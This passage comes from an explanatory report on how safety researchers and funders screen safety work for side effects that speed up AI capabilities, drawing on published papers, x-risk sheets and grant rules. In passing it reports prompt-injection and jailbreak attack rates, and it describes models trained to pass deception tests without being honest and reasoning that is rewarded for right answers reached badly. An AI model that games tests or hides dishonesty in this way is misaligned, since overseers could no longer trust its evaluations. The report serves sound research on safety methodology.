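Here *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly, and *m* is the margin. The constants give an 80 percent chance of passing if the true difference is zero. Singh compared original models with compressed ones, which are shrunk so that they take less computing to run, and found that the typical *d* on MMLU was 14 percent. At that rate, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. Safety training may well change more answers than compression does, and a team would then need even more questions. A team that requires a method to pass ten tests should also plan for more than an 80 percent chance on each, because if the tests were independent, a method with no effect would pass all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

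Few teams do any of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a margin in advance. The sample is small and comes from a different field, but the papers on safety training discussed below have similar weaknesses.

Choosing the margin takes judgement. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing it on something that matters in practice rather than picking a round number. A screener who worries about the pace of AI could base it on how long the field would normally take to make the same gain. If scores on a test normally rise 6 points a year, a margin of 1 point equals two months of ordinary progress.

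A team can also report the smallest margin its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of whether language models can describe their own computation. For the truthful-answers team, this margin is 0.5 + 0.94, or about 1.4 points. Reporting it prevents a team from choosing a convenient margin after seeing its results, though someone still has to decide whether 1.4 points is small enough.

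Developers worry that safety training will make their models worse, so they usually test for losses. A screener looking for externalities needs to know how large a gain in general ability is consistent with the data. A test that looks only for losses will pass a method no matter how much it improves the model.

### Four published results

The two kinds of number now appear together in many papers on safety training, though often for a different purpose. The clearest recent case of a method like C comes from Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*. They have a base model write worked reasoning about both ordinary and dangerous requests. They then train the model on that material, about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). These are the averages before and after for the Qwen3 models, with seven benchmarks on each side:

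| Model size | Attacks that succeed | General ability | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 billion | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 | 3.0 |

The ratio nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, although the method is the same and successful attacks drop by a similar amount. It rises because the larger models started with better general scores and had less room to improve.

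Much of the gain in general ability probably comes from practice at answering questions, which the new training includes, rather than from new ability. A base model may know an answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires. After ordinary assistant training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 with the method. Without the method, it scored 73.6 when the assistant training used the model's own reasoning and 78.3 when it used reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. The safety gain held in both comparisons, with attacks succeeding 3.4 percent of the time with the method and 12.6 and 10.5 percent without it.

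The paper does well on several parts of the protocol. Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama on a broad set of benchmarks, but used only 300 questions from each. The headline comparison is unfair because the original model received no extra training, but another experiment partly makes up for this by keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying the share of dangerous requests. With only ordinary requests, attacks still succeeded often, so greater general ability alone doesn't explain the improvement in safety. With only dangerous requests, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused many harmless requests and its general scores fell. Resistance to attacks is barely correlated with general ability across models, so most of the safety gain is beyond what the change in general ability would predict. The method meets the looser standard but not the stricter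 one, because improving general ability is one of its declared aims.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to a model's training data, where they made up about 1 percent of the total. They then asked the model which of two actions an AI assistant would take in a series of risky situations. The share of harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. On questions drawn from sources for which they had written no documents, it fell from 40 to 6 percent, which suggests that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points.

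This is close to method B, with a small loss instead of no change. The comparison is fairly clean, because the researchers trained each model from scratch and the total amounts of training text differed by only about 1 percent. They tested only one size, 6.9 billion parameters, which is understandable because each run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They describe the capability loss as minimal, but a developer that had set a margin of 2 points could not rely on a result that allows a loss of 4. The result is reassuring for someone who wants to avoid speeding up AI, since the scores show no sign of a general gain. The larger doubt is about the safety measure, which records what a model chooses in a written scenario, not what it does with real tools.

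Chen and colleagues illustrate the trouble with checks for losses. Their agents proposed 1,601 training methods to address ten failures, including deception and jailbreaks, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method got a harm score of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. One of the least successful methods that still passed the check got 7.8.

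All ten winning methods passed the check on general ability, yet all ten lowered scores on a test of instruction following. Five of them, including prompt injection, lowered scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The check rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, so with 200 questions a method's score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to be rejected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they describe the check as ruling out a collapse rather than certifying that ability is unchanged. The abstract's claim that the methods largely preserve general capability is fair for knowledge, since MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, but generous for instruction following. A paired test with a 5-point margin would have failed most of these methods unless it used far more than 200 questions.

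*ACTR* (2026) describes safety training for models that answer in several languages, and it reports gains in general ability as a benefit, under the heading of preserving utility. On a multilingual knowledge test, the score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 42.3 to 49.0 percent. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 55.1 to 55.5 percent on the same test, but from 85.0 to 89.2 percent on multilingual mathematics, where Gemma was already near 92 percent. Someone worried about capabilities externalities would want to know whether Gemma's gain on the knowledge test holds up in repeated training runs, and whether the same amount of ordinary multilingual training would have produced it.

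### What the numbers leave out

The two measurements require a method that a team can add to a model and remove again. A team can't add or remove an insight this way, so the measurements would not have shown that the discovery of induction heads would inspire new designs.

These measurements can also miss ways to reuse a method for another purpose. The system that Chen and colleagues' agents used to find narrow training methods has broader uses. It reads the literature, proposes a method, trains a model, checks the score and tries again, at about $4 an hour for each agent, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. A developer could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics and leave most of the system as it is. Similarly, a developer could keep Zhao and colleagues' recipe for self-written reasoning and leave out the dangerous requests. Measuring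 the safer models wouldn't show how well either adaptation would work.

A team can test directly whether a safety method "can be used," in Hendrycks and Mazeika's words, to improve general ability. It gives the method and a fixed budget to an engineer who had no part in the safety project, and asks for the largest possible improvement in general ability. A second engineer gets the same task and budget, but uses the best published technique. If the safety method does no better, the team has some evidence that others won't want it for that purpose. The test is weak evidence about what a large developer could do with a thousand times the budget, but it is stronger than a before-and-after comparison in which nobody was trying to raise general ability.

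The measurements also leave out the extra revenue from wider deployment. This revenue is likely to be largest for the methods that do best on the protocol, because they make a model safer without making it less capable.

Wider deployment is more worrying when the model is less safe than it appears. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged the argument that safety work could create a false perception of safety and lead companies to release models earlier. They thought this was mostly a future danger, because many companies then had no credible safety efforts that could falsely reassure them. Chen and colleagues' results show how such reassurance could arise. Their agents produced a method that closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the prompt-injection benchmark they were optimising for. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and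 widened it by 11.9 percent on a third.

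## Recording the judgement and deciding what to publish

The team working on truthful answers found that training the model to admit ignorance changed its general scores by less than the 2-point margin, and that fewer false answers reach users. Before sharing the work, the team still has to record its judgement in a form a reviewer can check and decide who should read the result.

### The x-risk sheet

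Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet has 15 questions. The first eight are about how the work might reduce existential risk, and the last leaves room for anything else. The six in between deal with general capabilities:

| Question | What the researchers answer | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written |
| 10 | In what way could it speed up general capabilities or a catastrophe? | Written |
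| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Tick box |
| 12 | Does it help with anything on the long list of general capabilities? | Tick box |
| 13 | Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task? | Tick box |
| 14 | Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Tick box |

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers answer question 9 by anticipating objections or by saying what would change their minds. The truthful-answers team could write that the 90 percent interval for the change in general ability is −0.4 to 1.4 points, and that the team would withdraw its claim of neutrality if a repeat run showed a gain of more than 2 points. A reviewer can check that answer, but not a bare statement that the work improves only safety.

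Question 13 substitutes for measuring a capabilities correlation, using evidence about people instead of models. Education predicts how many factual questions a person gets right, so a team that planned to teach its model more facts would tick the box. It is less clear that education predicts whether people admit ignorance. The question takes a minute to answer, but it doesn't help with tasks people don't face, such as resisting a string of text computed to make a language model misbehave.

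Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, so one ticked box isn't enough to reject a project. A blank box is even less informative. They tell researchers to leave a box blank if the question doesn't apply, so the reader can't tell whether a blank means "no", "not applicable" or "we didn't think about it".

Question 8, earlier in the sheet, covers the opposite fault. Researchers tick it if their approach greatly reduces general ability or economic usefulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat this as a sign that developers won't adopt the approach unless regulators require them to. They filled in example sheets for five existing papers, including one on training image classifiers to resist attacks. They ticked question 8 for that paper because the method lowers accuracy and makes training more expensive. They left questions 11 and 12 blank, although other researchers had used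 the same kind of training to improve language models. They explained that this was a one-off gain and wasn't part of the paper.

Under this narrow reading of the questions, a team could publish a method that anyone can reuse, apply it only to a safety problem, and leave every box blank. Question 9 allows an answer about the whole line of work, so a screener who worries about reuse should ask for one.

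### Four published sheets

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes how to test AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows, by looking for contradictions. For example, a chess engine should rate a position and its mirror image equally, and a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent. On the sheet at the end of the paper, the researchers answer question 9 in one sentence: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Under question 10, they accept that later attempts to make systems pass such tests could improve capabilities, but say this is true of all evaluation research and that their paper isn't particularly likely to have that effect. They leave questions 11 to 14 blank.

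Their own results make the blank at question 14 debatable. The researchers checked whether the chess engine Leela rates a position the same before and after its own recommended move. When Leela examined a single position before answering, its two ratings differed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 53.9 percent of cases. When it searched 3,200 positions, which makes it a much stronger player, the figure was 6.5 percent. GPT-4 was also more consistent than the weaker GPT-3.5 on three of the four forecasting tests. Someone could therefore get a better consistency score by building a stronger system. But two versions of another engine, Stockfish, tuned to play about equally well, failed the same check in 17.0 and 25.6 percent of cases, so strength isn't the whole explanation. A capabilities correlation would have been more useful to a reviewer than a blank.

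The three other sheets differ mainly in how hard the researchers looked for ways their work could do harm. *The Expertise Problem* has the frankest sheet. Its researchers concede that reward modelling could improve capabilities, but argue that their work mainly demonstrates a problem and doesn't offer a general technique for solving it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test of hazardous knowledge discussed earlier, also covers unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. The paper answers question 9 by pointing out that unlearning takes abilities away. Under question 10, it raises the concern that the benchmark could become a roadmap for people who want to cause harm, and reports that an extensive process was used to handle sensitive information. This danger is real but has nothing to do with general capabilities, so a team can have good reason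 to hold something back even when its work passes every test of capabilities externalities.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) covers reading and steering a model through its internal activity, for instance to influence whether it lies. The paper states that the work doesn't broadly improve general capabilities, because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. Under question 10, it suggests that people might worry less about deceptive AI and so race harder to build AI. It doesn't consider the more direct possibility that engineers could use the same steering to get better answers from a model.

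Teams fill in these sheets about their own work, so a weak answer to question 10 usually means that nobody tried hard to find a better one. A reviewer can address this by writing their own answer before reading the team's, then asking about any differences.

### What funders require

Funders can screen with more authority because they can refuse to pay. The US National Science Foundation came closest to a formal rule in February 2023, when it announced a $20 million programme with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by raising its scores on ordinary measures of performance that have nothing to do with safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

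*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post announcing the programme, said that research with high capabilities externalities was explicitly out of scope. A commenter objected that the clause excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent, as measured by standard tests. The commenter thought it didn't clearly exclude research that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools and insights that are more useful for capabilities than for safety.

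The commenter is right about the wording, and other parts of the announcement support that reading. NSF wrote that safety may sometimes require methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic", which someone trying to minimise externalities would hesitate to invite. Applicants had to include sections on the system's components, the rationale, a safety plan and validation, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them. It required no section on general capabilities, so reviewers had to work out whether the exclusion applied.

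The clause does handle the two plans for the server agent well. Most of the original plan's benefit came from greater general ability, so NSF should have turned it down. The separate checker would have been eligible, and so would an interpretability tool that also showed engineers which parts of a model they could delete to save money, however much they saved.

The programme also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, even though Hendrycks had rated image robustness as one of the easiest areas to keep neutral. Funders set scope rules for many reasons, so a screener shouldn't treat a funder's list as a ranking of externalities. The projects NSF supported include work at Harvard on mathematical assurances that AI systems won't stray from their intended behaviour, and a design for safer autonomous systems by teams in Illinois and South Carolina. Nothing in those descriptions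 suggests that the clause was hard to satisfy. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

Two later funders had no comparable clause in their selection criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, in July 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* has criteria for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. Reviewers consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but only when judging whether the research is technically and logistically feasible. Under actionability, applicants should explain how they will disseminate their findings and "how the research aligns with industry or regulatory needs". The second requirement reverses the demand question, since a proposal gains if developers want the research. That makes sense for a fund that is backed by Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, among others,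 and offers venture capital for commercial alignment products, and it may well get more safety methods into use. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme until May 2026, with grants of up to $5 million or more. Reviewers look for "a plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems", but they do not have to consider whether the work would also make those systems more capable. The organisation is stricter about measurement, warning applicants that a benchmark is uncompetitive without a credible argument that it measures what they claim and stays valid when people optimise for it. This requirement would catch some safetywashing,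 but a valid measure of a safety property can still rise with general ability, as balanced accuracy did in the agent benchmark R-Judge.

Applicants to either funder could therefore win a grant without anyone asking about capabilities externalities. A screener at either one can still use the existing criteria by asking how much of the claimed risk reduction would remain after subtracting the gain in general ability.

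### Do forms change projects?

Nobody seems to have tested whether x-risk sheets change what researchers do, but there is some evidence from similar exercises. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later, it replaced the statement with a checklist. Researchers wrote these statements when submitting finished papers, so a statement could change only the write-up, the decision to submit, or the next project.

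Stanford University reviewed projects earlier, before releasing grant money. Its Ethics and Society Review required applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes to tell a panel what risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and the panel could ask for changes. It reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of the researchers who responded felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

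The Stanford result is encouraging but modest. It reflects the opinions of a small group of researchers, who have some reason to speak well of a process they must pass to get grants. The panel also considered harms in general, such as misuse and harm to minorities, and predicting an effect on the pace of AI would be harder. Still, the main lesson for someone designing a screen is probably the timing. The Stanford review takes place at the proposal stage, while the x-risk sheet, like the NeurIPS statement, usually appears at the end of a finished paper. A funder could ask for one sheet with the proposal and a second before publication. If a team expected no effect on coding and then found a gain of 4 points, both the prediction and the result would be on record.

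### Options for a doubtful result

Suppose the second sheet is worrying. The team can still do several things short of abandoning the work:

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | Feedback, credit, and others can build on it | The team can't take it back | Confirmations of known findings, most detection tools |
| Delay | Time to find out how useful it is for capabilities | Other safety researchers wait | Doubts that a test could settle |
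| Share with a trusted group | Reaches the people most likely to use it for safety | Less scrutiny, and a risk of leaks | Basic insights into how models work |
| Publish only the safety part | Others learn about the problem or the test | Nobody can check what is missing | Results that split cleanly |
| Drop it | Frees the team's time | Loses the safety benefit | Work with no safe audience |

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, whose 2023 post on interpretability came up earlier, recommend deciding what to publish by comparing how easily a result advances alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. They describe a series of progressively wider audiences. A researcher can send a private draft to a few people, post on a specialist forum where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment, release a public preprint, or publish a paper at a large conference. The direct benefits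 for alignment come mostly from a small community, so the narrower options capture much of them. A wider audience mainly adds newcomers, legitimacy and citations. Choosing a narrower option isn't completely reliable, because a post can spread on social media and reach a much wider audience, as happened to some of Neel Nanda's work.

They advise caution because publication is hard to reverse. They also warn researchers against relying on a record of harmless publications. Most findings hardly matter while a few matter enormously, so publishing five minor results without causing harm is little evidence that publishing a basic insight would be safe.

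Some of Marius and Lawrence's reasons for withholding work have little to do with general capabilities. They would keep some tests for deception in reserve, because developers who can see every test may train their models against them and end up with systems that pass without being honest. This is a good reason for a benchmark team to publish its method and a sample of the questions but not the full set.

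#### When a delay is worth it

Suppose a team thinks that publishing its result would do 100 units of good, with a 10 percent chance of also speeding up capabilities enough to do 600 units of harm. Publishing at once is then worth 100 − 60 = 40 units on average. Permanently restricting the result to a trusted group yields only half the benefit, or 50 units. If there is a one in five chance of a leak, the expected harm falls to 12 units, so this option is worth 50 − 12 = 38 units on average.

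Suppose the team instead shares the result with the group and spends three months testing whether it helps capabilities, for instance with the two-engineer test from the previous section. If the result proves harmless, the team publishes it, which is worth 95 units after losing 5 to the delay. If it proves harmful, the team keeps it in the group, which is worth 50 − 120 = −70 because of the risk of a leak. The average is 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 70 = 78.5 units, almost twice as much as publishing at once. Even a test that missed half the harmful cases would average about 57.

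A team that waited three months and then published anyway would get about 35 units, which is worse than not waiting. The delay is worthwhile only if the team uses it to learn something that could change the decision.

#### When the safety part can stand alone

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* is an example of partial publication. A reader can run the checks without knowing what the researchers left out. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could have published their winning training methods without the automated system that found them. In Zhao and colleagues' work, the same recipe made models safer and raised their general scores, so there was nothing to cut. A useful test is whether another team could still check the safety claim after the cut. If not, readers have to take the claim on trust.

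Partial publication can also reveal more than the team intends. Other researchers who learn that a method works know where to look, even without the details.

#### When to drop the work

Stephen Casper thinks that if work is too risky to publish, researchers should often avoid doing it at all, since secret results can still be misused or copied. If someone has to do risky work, he would leave it to people who won't gain a windfall from it. Nanda agrees that a team with a result too harmful to publish would probably have done better to choose another project. Their advice is most useful before a project begins. A team that already has the result can't recover the time it spent, so it should compare only what it can do next.

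### The case for closing some interpretability research

The sharpest disagreement about publication has been over interpretability. In 2023, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued for partial secrecy. He wanted interpretability research to grow, and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities and that making it private then would hold it back. But he expected that if the field ever became good enough to matter, it would come across serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to go private before that point.

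He preferred a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought anyone who wanted AI insights kept quiet should worry about open capabilities research long before open interpretability research. He presented all this as a trade-off for researchers to weigh, and said the reasons for openness might be stronger.

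Lucius, who contributed to the post by Marius and Lawrence, had similar worries. Researchers at different organisations had hardly any system for exchanging sensitive results, so he wanted the field to set one up early, with proper vetting or at least honour-based promises of confidentiality. He thought building it during a crisis would take up time when it was most valuable.

Critics replied that secrecy would hold back a field that was still tiny. One argued that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing does far more for the smaller group. For example, if a paper saves a week for each of 100 interpretability researchers and for 10 of 10,000 capabilities researchers, it saves ten times as much interpretability work as capabilities work, and the difference is even larger as a share of each field. The argument fails for the rare paper that helps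 everyone who builds models, the kind Soares had in mind.

The same critic thought researchers should hold back a result only if they have a specific reason to think it could do harm. Physicists kept some graphite measurements secret in 1940 because they saw how the measurements could help someone build a reactor. Withholding physics in general, out of a vague worry that someone might use it to build a bomb, would have achieved very little.

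Another reply is that the effect of secrecy depends on how interpretability improves. If the field needs one great insight, a small closed group might find it. But if progress comes from software that thousands of people use, complain about and repair, as it did with the main programming libraries for AI, secrecy would hold it back much more. The writer who made this argument would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. That trade seems reasonable if the tools reveal dangerous behaviour, but poor if engineers use them mainly to make models stronger.

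Those who favoured less publicity answered that capabilities researchers also learn from such work. James Payor, one of them, thought that Anthropic's early work on language models' internal mechanisms was excellent but probably harmful to publish. He suggested recruiting people through workshops with selected participants, because work designed to attract attention also attracts capabilities researchers. This surprised Nanda, who saw drawing many researchers into the field as a huge benefit. A mathematics lecturer added that academics will publish something anyway, so persuading them to publish on interpretability is an improvement even if some of that work could also advance capabilities.

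The disagreement is partly about how much publication decisions matter. One participant guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 percent, and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. That looks high beside Christiano's estimate of less than 1 percent for all safety researchers together. If Christiano is closer, most publication decisions matter little, and a team should reserve its caution for the few results that change how people design or train models. Richard, another contributor to the 2023 post, went further and would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work, because he ranked its risks far down his list of worries.

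Beginners, at least, can safely ignore most of this. Marius and Lawrence advise those who are still worried to ask a more experienced researcher.

### Secrecy as an organisation's policy

MIRI tried secrecy on a larger scale in 2018, when it announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One of its reasons was that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to keep judging whether an idea was safe to publish. Two years later MIRI reported that this research had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. Secrecy wasn't necessarily to blame, since most ambitious research fails. But because so little of the work was public, outsiders could neither point out mistakes during the work nor learn much from it afterwards.

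In 2022, Conjecture published an internal policy on hazardous information that sorted projects into three levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, a defined group such as the whole company could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. This is more flexible than a single default because a team can share a harmless project without reconsidering whether to share a dangerous one. However, people on separate secret projects can't help one another and may not know that they are working on the same problem.

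One writer on interpretability used a thought experiment to illustrate a further difficulty for a closed laboratory. If the laboratory never releases anything, its safety work helps no one else. If it shares results with a few leading AI companies, they can use them to strengthen their models, and if it publishes, everyone can. The companies best placed to apply a safety method are also best placed to exploit it, so a trusted group that includes them needs an enforceable rule about how members use the results.

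Few recent papers show signs of this kind of caution. Zhao and colleagues published their training recipe, and Chen and colleagues described their automated research system, although developers could reuse both to raise general ability. Teams are more careful with information that could directly help someone hurt people, as *The WMDP Benchmark* shows. Public funders reinforce this openness. AISI, for example, asked applicants how they would share their findings. A team that wants to withhold a result to avoid speeding up AI progress will therefore usually have to raise the issue itself, preferably before it signs a grant agreement that commits it to publish.

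## How often the screens have been right

Nobody appears to have systematically checked how often these screens were right. To do so, a researcher would need a list of projects that records what the screener decided before each one began and whether the work was later found to have made AI systems more capable in general. Funders and research groups don't seem to keep such lists.

The closest thing to a record of how often the screens have been right is the dataset behind *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a forum report on the reverse question of how far safety papers depend on capable models. Better models made safety techniques more effective and did much of the routine scoring, classifying and data generation, but researchers usually demonstrated a paper's core idea on a model short of the frontier. The median dependence score was 3 for evaluations and benchmarks, 2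 for interpretability and 1 for theory. These findings support Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice that safety researchers let others supply new capabilities, but they don't measure how often safety researchers have supplied them. The only evidence on that is one partial test and a handful of well-known cases.

### The 2022 ratings against the 2024 correlations

In 2022 Hendrycks rated twelve research areas on whether general progress helps the area and whether the area helps general progress. The correlations Ren and colleagues measured two years later bear directly on only the first question. They cover only five of the twelve areas, because fields such as anomaly detection, Trojans and transparency had no well-established benchmarks.

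| Area | Does general progress help? (Hendrycks, 2022) | Correlation with general ability (Ren and colleagues, 2024) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | It probably does harm | −46.1% for avoiding power in text adventure games | Good |
| Honesty | Little evidence that it does | −66.8% for avoiding sycophancy | Good, if flattery counts as dishonesty |
| Moral decision-making | It can | 82.2% on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement | Right direction, but a very strong effect |
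| Adversarial robustness, images | Barely | −41.8% on PGD, 97.9% on ImageNet-A | Split |
| Adversarial robustness, text | Barely | −28.4% to −42.8% on jailbreaks, 81.5% on ANLI | Split |
| Calibration | Often, but some general methods harm it | 20.1% for text and 15.2% for images, using RMS error | Good |

The robustness results split because only some of the tests adapt to the model. PGD is an attack that adjusts a picture's pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error, so every classifier faces an attack computed against it. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often misclassify, and a better classifier recognises more of them. ANLI is a similar set of text examples that people wrote to fool the language models of the time. Newer models do much better on both sets. Ren and colleagues think such benchmarks may once have measured something separate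 from general ability, so a benchmark that passes the screen can later fail it.

Hendrycks partly foresaw the correlation between ETHICS scores and general capabilities. Although he had called capabilities externalities in moral decision-making "readily avoidable", he had also rated it as an area that general progress helps. ImageNet-A is a clearer miss, since he had said that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness.

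The image results also need care, because all 63 classifiers in that part of the study had received adversarial training, which is known to reduce ordinary accuracy. The −41.8% may mostly reflect how heavily each developer trained for robustness. A screener can't tell from it whether ordinary classifiers become easier or harder to attack as they improve.

Even a correlation of 97.9% is much weaker evidence than an observed externality. The correlation for ETHICS suggests that a model that is better at most things will also answer moral questions better. A capabilities externality would run in the opposite direction, with training on moral questions making the model better at most things, and nobody has shown that. To observe one, someone has to find a system that became more capable because of a safety project.

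The test isn't independent either, because Hendrycks and Mazeika worked on both papers and Hendrycks contributed the idea for the 2024 study. One reason to trust the result anyway is that it reflects badly on ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which were created by teams he led.

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments predict correlations poorly. They list plausible arguments for and against working on each area, then measure the benchmarks' correlations. This shows that people can argue either side, but it doesn't test how well an experienced researcher can predict the results. The 2022 ratings are the closest thing to such a prediction, and they were fairly accurate. However, Hendrycks already knew some of the relevant facts, including the difference between the Brier score and calibration error, so a screener without his background would probably do worse.

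### Three cases, screen by screen

The cases people cite most often are human-feedback training, step-by-step supervision and induction heads. The table reconstructs what a careful screener could have concluded when each result came out. It makes the screens look more accurate than they would have been at the time, because whoever fills it in now knows what happened next.

| Screen | Human feedback (InstructGPT, 2022) | Step-by-step supervision (2023) | Induction heads (2022) |
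|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and method | Warning: trains on task preferences | Warning: trains reasoning directly | Pass: transparency had shown no effect on capabilities |
| Demand question | Warning: product teams and teams that train models | Warning: teams that train models | Unclear: no obvious user |
| Benchmark correlation | Warning: preference scores follow general ability | Warning: the score was a mathematics test | No benchmark to check |
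| Before-and-after test | Depends on the choice of tests | Warning: mathematics scores rose | No method to add or remove |
| X-risk sheet | Warning: instruction following is on the list | Warning: reasoning is on the list | Boxes blank, so only the written answer could help |

### Human-feedback training

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in early 2022, it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post published soon afterwards, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because it matched the larger model's performance with about a hundredth of the parameters. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that modelling users' preferences can have "predictable capabilities externalities".

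This was a real warning, but it was easier to make than it now seems because InstructGPT was already public. Christiano and his colleagues had begun in 2017 by training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. A screener looking at that work would have had little reason to expect a popular chatbot five years later.

A before-and-after test might also have missed the effect. OpenAI found that training with human feedback slightly lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including some for reading comprehension and translation. A team relying on those tests would have seen a small loss and called the method capabilities-neutral. It would have caught the gain only by testing instruction following, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list as a general capability but OpenAI's alignment team regarded as the project's aim.

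ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew money and attention to AI, but people disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant treated ChatGPT as equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, reasoning that it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that ChatGPT made an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT.

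The two sides disagree less than it sounds. A participant who rejected the $10 billion figure was willing to accept it as a share of total AI investment, broadly defined, of $200 billion to $500 billion. That 2 to 5 percent increase is the basis for the guess, mentioned earlier, that AI arrived a week or two sooner.

All these figures concern ChatGPT, and human feedback was only one ingredient in it. Christiano argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, worked nearly as well at the time, and that developers could fix many obvious faults by cruder means. If ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by four weeks, and a chatbot trained only by imitation would have had two-thirds of that effect, human feedback would account for about nine days. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide some evidence for Christiano's side, perhaps unintentionally. They point out that recommendation,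 advertising, search and translation systems already used human feedback, so companies were familiar with the general idea.

His critics consider longer-term effects. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, lists side effects on capabilities among the method's faults, because reinforcement learning had already made base models more capable and could make them much more so. The post turned out to be right about reinforcement learning, though the largest later gains came from rewarding correct answers rather than answers people liked.

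*What just happened?*, another online essay, makes the broader accusation that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing frontier AI over the past decade, and that their work helped the three leading companies pursue AGI "under the banner of safety". As a result, it argues, the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. A participant in a related debate argued that estimates of externalities should include the help that safety-minded people gave in founding AI companies. Christiano's estimate of less than 1 percent excludes such help because it covers only the by-products of safety research. If the accusation is right, the largest effects came from career choices and company strategy, which a screener judging one paper at a time would have missed.

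Christiano still stands behind his work on human feedback from 2017 to 2020, but he rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. So both sides agree that a paper on human feedback doesn't automatically count as progress in safety. The 2022 warnings should count as correct about the kind of effect. Whether the externality was large is still a matter of judgement, and depends mostly on whether it includes everything that followed ChatGPT.

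### Step-by-step supervision

Process supervision, or step-by-step supervision, rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. The safety argument for process supervision is that it teaches a model reasoning that people have checked and approved, whereas outcome supervision may teach it to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

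OpenAI researchers tested the idea on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a grading model on the labels. Another model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the grader picked the one it rated highest. The solutions chosen by the grader trained on steps were right on 78.2 percent of the test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a grader trained on final answers.

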